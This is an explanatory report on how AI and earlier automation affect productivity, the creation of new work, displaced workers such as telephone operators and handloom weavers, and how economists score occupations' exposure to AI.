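American productivity has grown by an average of 2.3% a year since the end of 2019. That is faster than the 1.5% average over the previous twelve years, but close to the 2.2% average since 1947. Productivity rose by 2.2% in 2025, according to Used Car News' *Productivity Jumped in Q4*, which reports the official figures. In the third quarter of 2026 it grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020.

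The evidence that AI caused the recent rise in productivity is thin. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a study by Federal Reserve Board staff, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI's effect on total productivity has been small so far and that the pickup probably reflects causes that predate generative AI. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* points to tighter immigration rules, which have removed many workers from farming and construction. Output per hour is low in those industries, so the average rises even if nobody produces more.

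The best opposing evidence comes from the information sector, which includes software and telecommunications and is where an early effect of AI ought to appear. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that the sector's productivity has grown much faster since generative AI arrived than it did before, and much faster than productivity in the economy as a whole. Manufacturing output per hour, by contrast, was 0.1% lower in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

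Fast productivity growth has not brought many new jobs. Total hours worked did not change in the third quarter, and employers added an average of only 63,000 jobs a month. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, suggests that the surge in productivity could explain the weak hiring. Weak hiring could also explain the surge, since firms that can't find workers, or don't want to hire, have to get more out of the staff they have.

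In 2024 Daron Acemoglu forecast that AI would add no more than about 0.66% to total factor productivity over ten years. He multiplied the share of work that firms would profitably do with AI in that time, 4.6%, by the labour cost saved on that work, 27%, and then by labour's share of costs, a little over half. The method is still good, but the inputs are out of date. His savings figure came from experiments with early chatbots, and his estimate of how much work would be profitable to automate relied on a study of computer vision.

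In the American survey, the saving on assisted work is about 26%, almost exactly what Acemoglu assumed, but workers already use AI for about 8% of their work, nearly twice the share he expected after a decade. Combined with his figure for labour's share of costs, these numbers give a productivity gain of about 1.2% by spring 2026. The St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* reports that the survey's own team, using a fuller model of production, estimated a potential gain of 1.1% by late 2024. If people's estimates of their own time savings are even roughly right, AI passed Acemoglu's ten-year forecast in less than four years.

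A gain of 1.2% since ChatGPT's release is only about a third of a percentage point a year, which is hard to see in official statistics. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated productivity growth for the year to the third quarter of 2026 at 2.1%, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. On 8 December it revised the figure to 2.4%, a change about as large as AI's estimated annual contribution.

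## How much employment came from new kinds of work

Once people have all the cloth they want, making it cheaper no longer saves weavers' jobs, and those who leave the mills need other work. Some move into existing occupations, and others into work that hardly anybody did before. Tawil's statement that 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940 refers to this new work. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) based that figure on the lists that US census clerks use to look up job titles.

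### Eight decades of job titles

The census asks people to describe their job in their own words, and clerks look up each answer in an index to find its occupation code. According to the Census Bureau's *Changes to the Alphabetical Index of Occupations*, the index has more than 32,000 titles covering 570 occupations. When clerks repeatedly find a title they can't place, they report it to managers, who decide whether it is common and distinct enough to add. "Airplane designer" entered the index in 1950, "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "sommelier" in 2010.

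Autor and colleagues compared each edition of the index from 1930 to 2018 with the one before it. Software picked out possible new titles, and the researchers removed those that only reworded an old one. For example, they didn't count "software applications developer" because the index already had "software developer".

The index does not show how many people hold each title, so the share of workers doing new work has to be estimated. The method assumes that if half the titles in an occupation were new, half its workers did new work. Across all occupations, this gives roughly 60% of workers in 2018, ranging from 46% in factory production to 74% among professionals.

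This estimate is probably too high. In the 1940 census, where researchers can see what each person wrote, the number of people in new titles rises less than one for one with the share of titles that are new. The same four economists have since studied confidential survey data on individual workers. Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* (2026), a summary of that study, reports that 18% of American workers in 2011–2023 had jobs introduced since 1970. If new work had arrived at a steady pace since 1940, the 60% figure would imply a share closer to 40%. Part of the difference may be because more new work appeared before 1970 than after it.

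### What the 60% does not mean

Counting new job titles can overstate the amount of new work, because a new title doesn't always mean new tasks. A solar panel electrician mostly does what other electricians do, with some extra knowledge, and waiters were recommending wine long before "sommelier" entered the index. Work is rarely as new as that of the Wright brothers, who described themselves as bicycle merchants in the 1900 census and as aeroplane inventors in 1910. Counting titles can also miss new work, because the tasks can change while the title stays the same, as happened with secretaries.

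About 47 million Americans had jobs in 1940 and about 156 million in 2018, so the 40% who still worked under old titles in 2018 numbered around 62 million, more than all the Americans employed in 1940. The 60% figure therefore doesn't mean that 60% of the jobs of 1940 disappeared. Because the Census Bureau doesn't systematically delete obsolete titles, the index can't show which kinds of work disappeared.

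Finally, the 60% is not the share of workers who would be unemployed without new work. Most solar electricians, for example, would be wiring houses if nobody had invented solar panels.

### Office machines before 1980, nail salons after

Between 1940 and 1980, new work was spread across occupations much as existing work was. Much of it was in middle-paid clerical and production jobs that people without a degree could get, such as operating office machines. A typist whose job disappeared in 1960 had a fair chance of finding new work at similar pay.

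After 1980, the amount of new work in middle-paid occupations fell sharply. For college graduates, new professional jobs fully offset the decline. For people with a high-school diploma or less, most of the replacement was in low-paid personal and health services, with a modest increase in professional work.

Middle-paid occupations were therefore losing work to computers and had also stopped gaining much new work. A payroll clerk who lost her job in 1995 could find new kinds of work, but most required a degree or paid less than payroll.

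New work seems to pay a little better than old work of the same type. In 1940, people with new job titles earned 6% more than similar people in the same broad occupation. The new work may not have caused the difference, because the people doing it may have been more capable in ways the census did not record.

### Which inventions create work

Autor and colleagues compared the text of US patents issued between 1920 and 2018 with two descriptions of each occupation. They counted a patent as automation if it closely resembled the Labor Department's account of the tasks that workers do. For example, a 1976 patent for processing mail automatically matched the tasks of mail handlers. They counted a patent as augmentation, meaning that it improves or extends what an occupation offers, if it resembled the occupation's job titles in the census list, which indicate what the occupation provides to customers.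 A 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails, for instance, matched the work of nail technicians.

Augmentation in this sense is narrower than the everyday idea of AI that "assists" people. It includes software that lets a bookkeeper sell clients a daily cash forecast they could never afford before, but not software that helps the bookkeeper write the same letters faster.

Augmentation and automation patents usually affect the same occupations, but in different ways. Over a decade, an occupation with 10% more augmentation patents gained about 2% more new job titles, while 10% more automation patents made almost no difference. Over the same period, 10% more augmentation patents raised an occupation's employment by about 0.4%, and 10% more automation patents lowered it by about the same amount.

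Inventors may be drawn to occupations that are already growing. To deal with this, Autor and colleagues used breakthrough patents, which differ from earlier patents but resemble many later ones. Breakthroughs are hard to predict, and they lead to more patents in the same field about 20 years later. The employment estimates use only the differences between occupations that result from these earlier breakthroughs.

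There is also a risk of circular reasoning, because the researchers used job titles both to identify augmentation patents and to count new work. They repeated the matching without the new titles and got similar results.

Demand also creates new work, even without an invention. Competition from Chinese imports slowed the appearance of new job titles in the occupations it affected, while changes in the population's age structure sped it up in others. These demographic changes help explain the new titles among care workers, waiters and housekeepers. Much of the new work for people without degrees therefore had little to do with technology.

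After 1980, augmentation patents had about half as much effect on new job titles as before, and automation patents seem to have reduced employment more than they had earlier. Autor and colleagues think their measures are too new to settle whether automation is speeding up.

### Displacement and reinstatement since 1947

Acemoglu and Restrepo reached a similar conclusion in their 2019 paper without observing any tasks or titles. They worked backwards from the labour share, which in the task model falls when machines take over tasks and rises when people get new ones:

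1. They took the change in the labour share of each American industry.
2. They removed the part they would expect from changes in the cost of labour compared with machines.
3. They treated the rest as a change in who does the tasks. If it lowered an industry's labour share over a five-year period, they counted it as displacement, and if it raised the share, as reinstatement.
4. They added up the industries, giving larger ones more weight.

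The table shows the results as annual effects on labour demand. The last column gives the growth in total pay per head of population, after inflation, from *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation* (2019), NBER's summary of the paper.

| Period | Displacement | Reinstatement | Net effect | Growth in total pay per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1987 | −0.48% | +0.47% | about 0 | +2.5% |
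| 1987–2017 | −0.70% | +0.35% | −0.35% | +1.33% |

New tasks made up for almost all the work that machines took over in the first period, but only half in the second. The resulting net loss in demand for labour, 0.35% a year, adds up to about 10% over 30 years. In manufacturing, displacement alone cut demand for labour by about 30%.

Annual growth in total pay fell by almost 1.2 percentage points between the two periods. The worse balance between displacement and reinstatement accounts for less than a third of the slowdown, and most of the rest comes from slower productivity growth. A shortage of new tasks therefore explains only part of the slower growth in American workers' pay after 1987.

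One weakness of the method is that many things besides technology change the labour share. If a few firms come to dominate an industry and raise their prices, the labour share falls and the method records displacement, even if no work has been automated. If a union wins a large pay rise, the method may record new tasks.

The method also captures only the net change when gains and losses happen together. Suppose software takes over tasks worth 5 percentage points of an industry's labour share, while new tasks add 4. The method records a displacement of 1 point and no new tasks. The rates in the table could therefore be well below the true ones. The second step relies on an assumption about how readily firms replace workers with machines when relative costs change.

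Still, job titles and labour shares are very different kinds of data, and both suggest that the balance moved against workers after the 1980s, which makes the direction of the change more believable than its exact size.

### What new tasks did for pay and hours

Acemoglu and colleagues estimated how new tasks affected the pay and hours of the workers who got them, using the same 500 groups of Americans as in their work on automation. Between 1980 and 2016, the hourly wage of a group with 10% more new tasks rose by 8.5% relative to other groups, and its hours of work per person rose by 26%.

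The wage estimate is plausible, but the hours estimate is hard to accept as it stands. In the task model, a group with 10% more tasks would work about 10% more hours if its pay were unchanged, with a smaller increase if its pay also rose. An increase of 26% suggests that the measure captures only some of the new tasks, or that something else raised the same groups' hours. For example, women moving into paid work may have entered growing professions at the same time as those professions gained new titles.

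### New work from AI so far

The census index adds new job titles too slowly to show what work AI has created. The bureau added "airplane designer" four decades after the Wright brothers' invention, and it barely updated the index between 2000 and 2010. Even if AI created many new kinds of job now, they might not appear in the index before Amodei's forecast period ends in 2030.

Surveys can detect new kinds of work more quickly. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard asked 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accountants, teachers and software developers, whether chatbots had given them new tasks (*Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, 2026). About 8% of chatbot users said yes where employers did nothing to promote the tools, compared with about 17% where employers encouraged their use or provided chatbots or training. Some workers who had never used a chatbot also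 reported new tasks because of them.

The new tasks involved producing content, such as drafts and ideas; checking the AI's output for quality and legal compliance; or fitting AI into the organisation's work, for example by writing rules for its use. Checking and integration are better candidates for new work because they would not exist without AI, whereas drafting with a chatbot is arguably an old task done with a new tool.

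Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or hours among workers with new AI tasks, just as they found none among chatbot users in general. Nearly all the new work they found was additional duties within existing jobs. Their survey is now two years old, and companies have since begun to use AI agents that do much longer pieces of work. As a result, there is more output to check, though AI may also be able to do more of the checking.

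Job adverts could show more recent changes, but they are difficult to interpret. Researchers have counted adverts that ask for generative-AI skills, but Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that these are a good guide to who uses general tools like chatbots. They are a worse guide to new work, because they can include both existing jobs that now ask for AI skills, such as a marketing job that requires experience with ChatGPT, and work that hardly existed in 2022, such as testing a company's AI agents.

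### Could AI do the new tasks as well?

Amodei replied to the lump-of-labour charge that AI would also be good at the new jobs. The economist Daniel Susskind made a related argument in 2020. He expects machines to push people into "an ever-shrinking set of activities". In *New Frontiers*, slides for a conference talk, Autor, Salomons and Seegmiller (2021) quote this as the view their data might test. They also cite the economist Wassily Leontief, who compared workers with the horses that tractors replaced.

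In the past, a new task usually went to people because nobody had yet built a machine for it. Engineers needed years to design one, and by then other new tasks had appeared. A general-purpose AI system may not need redesigning for each new task. If a company invents a new service and the system can learn it from a written description, people may never do that work.

The census study can't rule out that new tasks for machines have become more common, because it counts only new tasks that went to people. Autor and colleagues accept that automation may well create new tasks for machines, and say they can't measure them. Checking every card payment for fraud within a second is probably one such task, since no bank ever had a workforce that did it. If such tasks have become more common, the only sign in the index would be that new job titles appeared more slowly, which could have many other causes.

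The strongest evidence against the argument is the new work that came from demand. An ageing population needs more carers, and language models can't lift a patient. New job titles also tend to appear where expertise is scarce, and developers may have few examples to train a model on when only a handful of specialists have just begun to do a task. But the demand for carers protects mainly low-paid work, and the shortage of examples protects specialists only until enough exist.

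It would support the argument if new products and services took a growing share of spending while employing few people. So would a fall in reinstatement towards zero, as measured by Acemoglu and Restrepo's method, even as output grew quickly. Later rounds of the Danish survey might also support it if they showed fewer workers with new tasks at the firms that use AI most.

How long new work lasts may be the most informative sign. In digitised books, use of a new job title has typically fallen by only 20–50% in the 30 to 50 years after it entered the index. If companies hire many people in 2027 to check AI agents and need hardly any of them by 2030, that work will have lasted less time than it takes to train for most professions.

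## What happened to workers whose occupations were automated

To learn what happened to workers whose jobs were automated, researchers need records of the same people from before automation and from years afterwards, which counts of new job titles don't provide. Such records are rare for a whole occupation, but they exist for American telephone operators.

Early in the twentieth century, telephone operators connected every call by plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1920 AT&T, which dominated the American telephone industry, was the country's largest employer, and about half its staff were operators. Most were white, American-born women under 26. About 4% of working women in this group were operators at any one time, but up to 40% of operators left each year, so roughly one in seven of those born around 1900 did the job at some point.

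AT&T switched to dialling mainly because its network had become too complicated for people to run. When 10,000 households already have telephones, one more subscriber adds 10,000 possible connections. The company's engineers began recommending automatic exchanges for large cities in 1917. Dials were on 32% of its telephones by 1930 and 60% by 1940, but converting the whole network took until 1978.

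### Cities that switched and cities that waited

In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used this slow spread to measure how dialling affected workers. In cities of fewer than 100,000 people, AT&T usually converted every telephone at once, in a few minutes, after two or three years of preparation. Feigenbaum and Gross dated the switches from company records and some 26,000 newspaper pages, then used the census to follow 2,845 such cities from 1910 to 1940. By 1940, 261 of them had switched.

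The difference-in-differences method compares the change in young women's employment in cities that switched to dialling with the change in similar cities that still had operators. If employment fell by three percentage points in both groups, dialling had no effect on it. AT&T tended to convert larger cities first, so the comparison allows for city size. Otherwise the timing was partly arbitrary. Lawrence and Lowell, similar manufacturing towns ten miles apart in Massachusetts, switched in 1924 and 1939 respectively.

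After a switch, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50–80% immediately and permanently. That removed about 2% of all the jobs that young, white, American-born women held. Yet the share of the group in work did not change, because later cohorts found other jobs:

| Occupation | Change in share of working women aged 16–25 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Telephone operator | −1.5 |
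| Restaurant worker | +0.8 |
| Typist or secretary | +0.5 |
| Beauty parlour worker | +0.1 |

The margin of error on total employment is about 0.8 percentage points either way. The lost operator jobs came to 0.7% of all young women, working or not, so the total alone can't rule out a real loss. The growth in restaurant and office jobs is more convincing evidence that other work replaced the lost jobs, because it almost exactly matches the fall in operators.

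Replacement jobs typically paid about the same for women aged 19 to 22, but those aged 16 to 18 were more likely to end up in lower-paid jobs, according to Feigenbaum and Gross's summary of an early draft, *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers* (2021). The census did not record income until 1940, so these comparisons use the typical pay of each occupation. They would not show a fall in waitresses' wages if would-be operators had crowded into restaurants and pushed them down.

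### Why most cities recovered

The productivity effect can't explain the recovery. AT&T estimated that dialling saved 2.4 seconds per call, or less than an hour and a half a year for each business telephone, and telephone charges usually rose after a switch to dialling.

Feigenbaum and Gross favour the reinstatement effect. They counted help-wanted advertisements in local newspapers and found about 20% more for typists and waitresses after a switch to dial telephones, but no increase for stenographers or secretaries. They interpret this as employers finding new work for women who would otherwise have become operators.

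This only loosely fits the idea of new tasks, because typing and waiting at tables were not new. Ripple effects could also explain the recovery, if restaurants and offices expanded because young women had become easier to hire. Either explanation would produce more advertisements, and the census can't show whether pay in those jobs fell, as ripple effects would imply.

Recovery depended on local conditions. Young women's employment fell after automation in the cities hit hardest by the Great Depression, and it fell further where the slump was worse. Cities with more manufacturing also did worse, probably because factories mostly hired men. The spread of electricity and motor vehicles made no difference. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that advance notice helped, since newspapers reported the coming change and girls still at school could train for something else.

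### The operators who already had the job

Tracing the existing operators was harder, because most women changed their surname when they married, so their census records couldn't be matched by name. Feigenbaum and Gross found about 27,000 operators again ten years later using FamilySearch, a genealogy website where people build family trees and attach their ancestors' census entries. They compared each operator with working women of the same age, background and marital status in her neighbourhood, and compared cities that had switched with cities that had not.

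Ten years later, women who had been telephone operators before their city automated the work were about 8 percentage points less likely to be operators than they would otherwise have been. Very few had moved to other jobs in the telephone industry or to private switchboards. They were also about 4 points less likely to be working at all, and about 7 points less likely if they had been over 25. Those who still had jobs had moved, on average, to occupations with 5% lower typical pay, while their peers in other cities had moved to occupations with 8% higher typical pay.

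The older operators probably lost the most because they had made a career of the job. Many younger ones would have left within a few years anyway, often to marry, so the switch to dialling changed their plans less.

Data collected ten years apart also miss what happened to workers in between. In 1933 the US Women's Bureau published a survey of telephone operators displaced by dialling. A year after losing their jobs, 18 of the 78 women were back with the telephone company and 33 worked elsewhere, which leaves 27 with no reported job. Many of the women had been unemployed for a time and then earned less than before.

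### Handloom weavers

Britain's handloom weavers lost far more, and for much longer. In the 1780s, new spinning machines produced large amounts of cheap yarn, which increased the demand for weavers. The number of cotton weavers rose from about 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. They worked at home and were paid by the piece, and for some years around 1800 they earned far more than labourers.

Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, argues that hand weavers' high pay made it worthwhile to develop a machine. William Horrocks's power loom of 1802 passed the shuttle across the cloth about 35 times a minute, against 65 for a good hand weaver. It could still compete because it ran longer hours and the women who tended it earned less than hand weavers did. Allen calculates that if weavers had earned only their old, modest pay, the loom would have needed about 70 passes a minute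 to compete, a speed that took inventors nearly twenty more years to reach.

| Year | Weekly pay (old pence) | Handloom weavers | Cotton cloth woven by power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 240 | 184,000 | 0% |
| 1820 | 99 | 240,000 | 10% |
| 1830–32 | 75 | 227,000 | 55% |
| 1845 | not given | 60,000 | 95% |
| 1860 | not given | 10,000 | 100% |

Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) conclude in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that weavers' real pay more than halved between 1806 and 1820, while weekly pay in cotton factories stayed at about 120 pence.

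Acemoglu and Johnson advise caution about the exact numbers. Historians know more about piece rates than about how much each weaver produced. Weavers also seem to have worked longer as the rates fell, so their hourly pay probably dropped even more than their weekly pay. Some of the evidence comes from weavers who were petitioning Parliament for help and had a reason to exaggerate. But a parliamentary committee's figures also show that their earnings bought less food. A week's earnings bought an average of 281 pounds of basic foods around 1800 and 103 pounds by 1818–25.

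Historians disagree more about why hand weavers' pay fell than about whether it fell. MIT Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026) attributes the collapse in pay between 1800 and 1820 to the power loom. An older history, *The Industrial Revolution*, denies that machinery caused the weavers' early distress, since the power loom was "still in its infancy". In that account, low pay was partly why mechanisation was slow, because hand weaving had become so cheap that manufacturers had little reason to buy machines.

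The table supports the older view for the years before 1820. Pay had fallen by almost 60% when power looms still made only a tenth of the cloth. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment, and 56,000 more people had taken it up since 1806, so overcrowding probably caused much of the early fall in pay. The power loom better explains why pay never recovered and why the jobs disappeared after 1832. Allen dates the collapse in pay to the 1820s, which would mean machines played a larger role.

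Around 1770, weavers and building labourers earned similar amounts. By the middle of the nineteenth century, building labourers earned three to four times as much as weavers. Some historians stress weavers' dislike of factory discipline to explain why so many nevertheless stayed in the trade. Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on the lack of alternatives, since cotton factories employed only about 11,000 people in weaving in 1820.

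Hand spinners, who were mostly women, had lost their work a generation earlier. Their unemployment lasted from the 1780s until at least the mid-1830s, according to *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution*. The weaving boom created jobs, but these were concentrated in Lancashire, while women had spun in cottages all over the country. Economists at the time nevertheless thought that the boom had quickly absorbed the spinners, which encouraged the belief that machinery was harmless. The case is relevant to whether technology has ever caused large-scale, long-term unemployment, which the economic historian Joel Mokyr and many others doubt, as Schneider notes in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*.

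### Do older or younger workers lose more?

Studies of present-day workers agree that losing an occupation harms workers, but they disagree about who is harmed most. Feigenbaum and Gross cite a group of recent studies of declining occupations, including one from 2019 by Per-Anders Edin and co-authors, which generally found that workers lost both earnings and employment, and that younger or lower-skilled workers lost more. Anders Humlum's 2021 work on industrial robots found the harm concentrated among older displaced workers, as with the telephone operators. A 1993 study of displaced workers by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that age made little difference to their losses.

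The speed of the decline may explain some of this disagreement. When an occupation shrinks over 30 years, a 58-year-old can retire before the decline does much harm, while a 25-year-old has most of a career left in a weakening trade. When a machine replaces the work suddenly, the 25-year-old has built up little experience and can start again, but the older worker has years of experience that other employers don't pay for.

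### How quickly occupations have changed

Most occupations have shrunk far more slowly than telephone operator jobs did. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, measured how fast the mix of jobs has changed since 1880 with an index they call churn. They sorted all jobs into 20 broad groups and added up the size of the change in each group's share of employment over a decade, counting rises and falls alike. If sales jobs fall from 10% to 9% of employment and business jobs rise from 5% to 6%, churn is 2 points.

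By this measure, the most disruptive period was 1940 to 1970, when people were still leaving farms, cars were replacing railways and office work was growing quickly. The years from 1990 to 2017 were the calmest on record, even though they included the spread of the internet. *False Alarmism* (2017), from ITIF, a think tank that promotes innovation, also reported that occupational churn was at a historic low, using data back to 1850.

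The period of low occupational churn may have ended. Churn between 2010 and 2022 was higher than in any period since the 1970s, and almost all of the increase came after 2019. Retail sales fell from 7.5% to 5.7% of jobs between 2013 and 2023, while management and technical work grew. Deming and colleagues could not tell how much of this was a temporary result of the pandemic. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, too late to have caused the increase in churn.

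Churn measured across broad occupational groups misses a lot of disruption. A telephone operator who became a typist stayed within office work, so her move adds nothing to churn, even if it left her much worse off. Churn also doesn't show whether people retired, left by choice or lost their jobs.

If careers last 40 years and an occupation has equal numbers of workers of every age, about a quarter of them retire each decade. An occupation that shrinks more slowly than that can avoid dismissals by replacing only some of the people who retire.

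| Group | Period | Fall per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Farming, share of US jobs | 1880–1980 | 20–25% |
| Blue-collar production, share of US jobs | Since 1970 | About 20% |
| Office support, share of US jobs | 2012–2022 | 22% |
| Retail sales, share of US jobs | 2013–2023 | About 25% |
| British handloom weavers, number | 1835–1845 | 68% |
| Young operators in a city that switched, number | 1920–1940 | 50–80%, at once |

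The four American shares all fell slowly enough that retirements alone could account for the decline, which fits Autor's view that occupations change mostly between generations. The change could still be painful. Farmers' children often had to move to a city to find other work, and a factory that closes dismisses its 40-year-olds as well as workers near retirement. The weavers' decline was much too fast for retirements alone to explain.

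The telephone industry cut its operator workforce mostly by hiring fewer young women. Between 1930 and 1940, the number of young, white, American-born women working as operators in the industry fell from about 108,000 to 42,000, while the number of all other operators rose from about 74,000 to 110,000. AT&T still needed experienced staff for long-distance and information calls, and many of the older operators in 1940 had probably been young operators in 1930. The Depression and longer schooling also kept young women out of work in that decade, so automatic dialling was not the only cause of the fall in young operators.

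High turnover made this easier. If 40% of operators left each year, and all were equally likely to go, only 36 of every 100 would remain after two years and 22 after three. The exchange needed a full staff until the day it automated, but a manager with two or three years' warning could have filled the gaps with temporary workers and then dismissed relatively few permanent ones. Employers who respond to AI by hiring fewer juniors are also relying on departures to reduce their staff, which works more slowly in professions that people seldom leave.

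## Which jobs AI can reach, and what exposure scores leave out

Telephone operators lost their jobs quickly because one machine did almost all of their work. Most occupations combine more varied tasks, and AI can do some of them much better than others. Economists use an exposure score to estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. Tasks that AI only helps with raise the score in the same way as tasks it takes over, so a high score is not a forecast of job loss, though people often read it as one.

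### From a list of tasks to a score

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, produced the most widely cited scores. They started from the 19,265 tasks that O*NET lists for American occupations, and gave each task one of three ratings:

- **Direct exposure:** a worker with a chatbot could do the task at least twice as fast, at the same quality.
- **Exposure through software:** a chatbot alone would not be enough, but somebody could build software on top of the language model that would halve the time, for example by searching a company's records.
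- **No exposure:** neither would halve the time.

An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, and the tasks that O*NET calls "core" count double. Eloundou and colleagues calculated a low, a middle and a high score, in which a task exposed through software counts as zero, a half or one. Here is the calculation for a simplified bookkeeper, with ratings that follow their rules:

| Task | Weight | Exposure | Low | Middle | High |
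|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconcile bank statements | 2 | Through software | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Enter invoices | 2 | Through software | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Write to clients about missing receipts | 2 | Direct | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Explain the results in person | 2 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Collect paper records | 1 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total out of 9 | | | 2 (22%) | 4 (44%) | 6 (67%) |

The weights do not depend on how long a task takes. Writing to clients counts as much as reconciling statements, even if writing takes ten minutes a week and reconciling takes two days a week. Eloundou and colleagues concede that this gives some odd results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers.

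The ratings also depend on judgement. The human raters were the researchers and contractors who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models, so they knew the technology better than the occupations. GPT-4 also rated the tasks, and it chose the same one of the three ratings as the humans about two-thirds of the time.

On the middle exposure score, about 80% of American workers were in occupations where at least a tenth of the tasks were exposed, and 19% were in occupations where at least half were.

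### Exposure rises with pay and schooling

Robots mostly took work from machinists, welders and assemblers, and computers took it from clerks. Exposure to language models is highest among people who went to university:

| Education an occupation typically requires | Median pay | Middle exposure score (human raters) |
|---|---|---|
| No formal qualification | $31,900 | 10% |
| High-school diploma | $45,470 | 20% |
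| Associate's degree (two years of college) | $60,360 | 31% |
| Bachelor's degree | $78,375 | 47% |
| Master's degree | $79,605 | 46% |
| Doctoral or professional degree | $82,420 | 41% |

Occupations that people enter through an apprenticeship are an exception to the link between higher pay and higher exposure. Their median pay is about $56,000, but their exposure is only 4%. In 34 occupations, including dishwashers, stonemasons and motorcycle mechanics, the raters found no exposed tasks.

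Occupations with a lot of routine information work are more exposed to language models, as they were to computers. Because language models learn from examples and don't need explicit rules, they can also draft contracts and write programs, which older software could not. Occupations that depend heavily on writing and programming have the highest exposure scores.

The same pattern appears across countries. Office and knowledge work makes up 61% of employment in the United States, 14% in India and 5% in Mozambique. Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, estimated exposure in 141 countries and found that the white-collar share of jobs explains 91% of the differences in exposure. Luxembourg, with its large financial sector, is the most exposed, at 2.6 times the level of Burundi, where most people farm. Women are more exposed than men in 126 of the 138 countries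 with data for both, mainly because more of them do office and sales work.

### What people use AI for

People don't give AI every task it could feasibly do. In March 2026 Anthropic published a measure called observed exposure, based on how people use Claude. A task counts as covered if raters considered it feasible for a language model and people use Claude for it often enough at work. It gets full weight if they hand it over completely and half weight if they work on it with Claude. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each.

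In computer and mathematical occupations, 94% of tasks were feasible for AI, but Claude covered 33%. Some individual occupations came much closer to the feasible limit, with coverage of 75% for computer programmers and 67% for data entry workers. Another 30% of American workers were in occupations with no coverage, such as cooks and lifeguards.

Some of the gap comes from law, habit and the effort of connecting AI to other systems. For example, raters judged that a language model could speed up authorising drug refills, but Anthropic had not seen anyone use Claude for it. Part of the gap comes from the method, because the data cover only Claude and miss programmers who use a rival's product. Some work may also be missing because the measure counts only tasks that raters called feasible in 2023.

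Observed exposure may be slightly more useful for prediction. Official growth forecasts for 2024–2034 are 0.6 points lower for occupations with 10 percentage points more observed exposure, while the 2023 scores show no such link. But this only shows that the measure agrees with forecasts, not with actual job growth, and Anthropic notes that past official forecasts added little predictive value beyond simply extending existing trends.

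### The 47% estimate

In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford made the best-known earlier attempt to list the jobs at risk. They asked experts to label only occupations they felt sure machines could or could not take over. A statistical model then used those labels to estimate the risk for 702 occupations. The occupations it rated high risk made up 47% of American employment.

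Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected that people with the same job title do different work. Of ten bookkeepers, two might only enter figures while the other eight also visit clients and settle disputes. Rating the whole occupation puts all ten at high risk, but rating each worker's tasks might put only the first two at high risk. Using workers' tasks, they calculated that 9% of jobs were at high risk. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, describe the disagreement as unresolved, although researchers have mostly come to agree on rating tasks instead of whole occupations.

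Several groups that Frey and Osborne put at high risk, including office support staff, retail sales workers and bank tellers, have since shrunk as a share of the American workforce. But unemployment was low in mid-2026, so nowhere near 47% of workers have been left without jobs. Frey and Osborne estimated what machines could do, not how many jobs would disappear, and their list has been a better guide to which occupations would shrink than their total has been to the scale of the loss. Even their correct predictions were partly luck, since teller jobs declined mostly because customers stopped visiting branches.

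A similar list of jobs that firms might move abroad was less accurate. It marked about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable, but a decade later employment in most of them was still growing healthily, according to Anthropic.

### The order of the work

Averaging exposure over a job's tasks treats each task as independent. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) instead models work as a sequence of steps. A worker can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result, repeating until AI succeeds. If AI succeeds half the time, the worker checks two attempts on average.

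AI can also do several steps in a row, and then the worker checks only the final output. All the steps have to succeed, so more attempts fail, but the worker has far fewer things to check. Their example has three steps, with times in arbitrary units:

| Step | Time by hand | Time per check | AI's success rate | Expected time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
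| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is assigned separately, only step 3 is worth giving to AI, and the total is 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4 units. If AI does all three in a row, it succeeds in about 26% of attempts (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), so the worker checks the final output 3.9 times on average, at 4 units each, for a total of 15.6. AI does step 2 in this case, despite failing at it 70% of the time, because having a person do it would break the chain.

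Two jobs with the same exposure score can gain very different amounts from AI, depending on the order of their steps. Demirer and colleagues give the example of a job with two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two kinds of step alternate, doing everything by hand gives the lowest total, 28 units. If the two steps AI does fairly well are next to each other, AI can do both with a single check, and the total falls to 24.2.

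In the model, steady improvement in AI can also have sudden effects. In a two-step job that takes 14 units of time by hand, AI is of no use until its quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, passes 0.5. Raising quality from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the time to 10.4 units, because AI takes over the easy step. At about 0.92 it becomes worthwhile to have AI do both steps in sequence, and at 0.99 the job takes 4.5 units.

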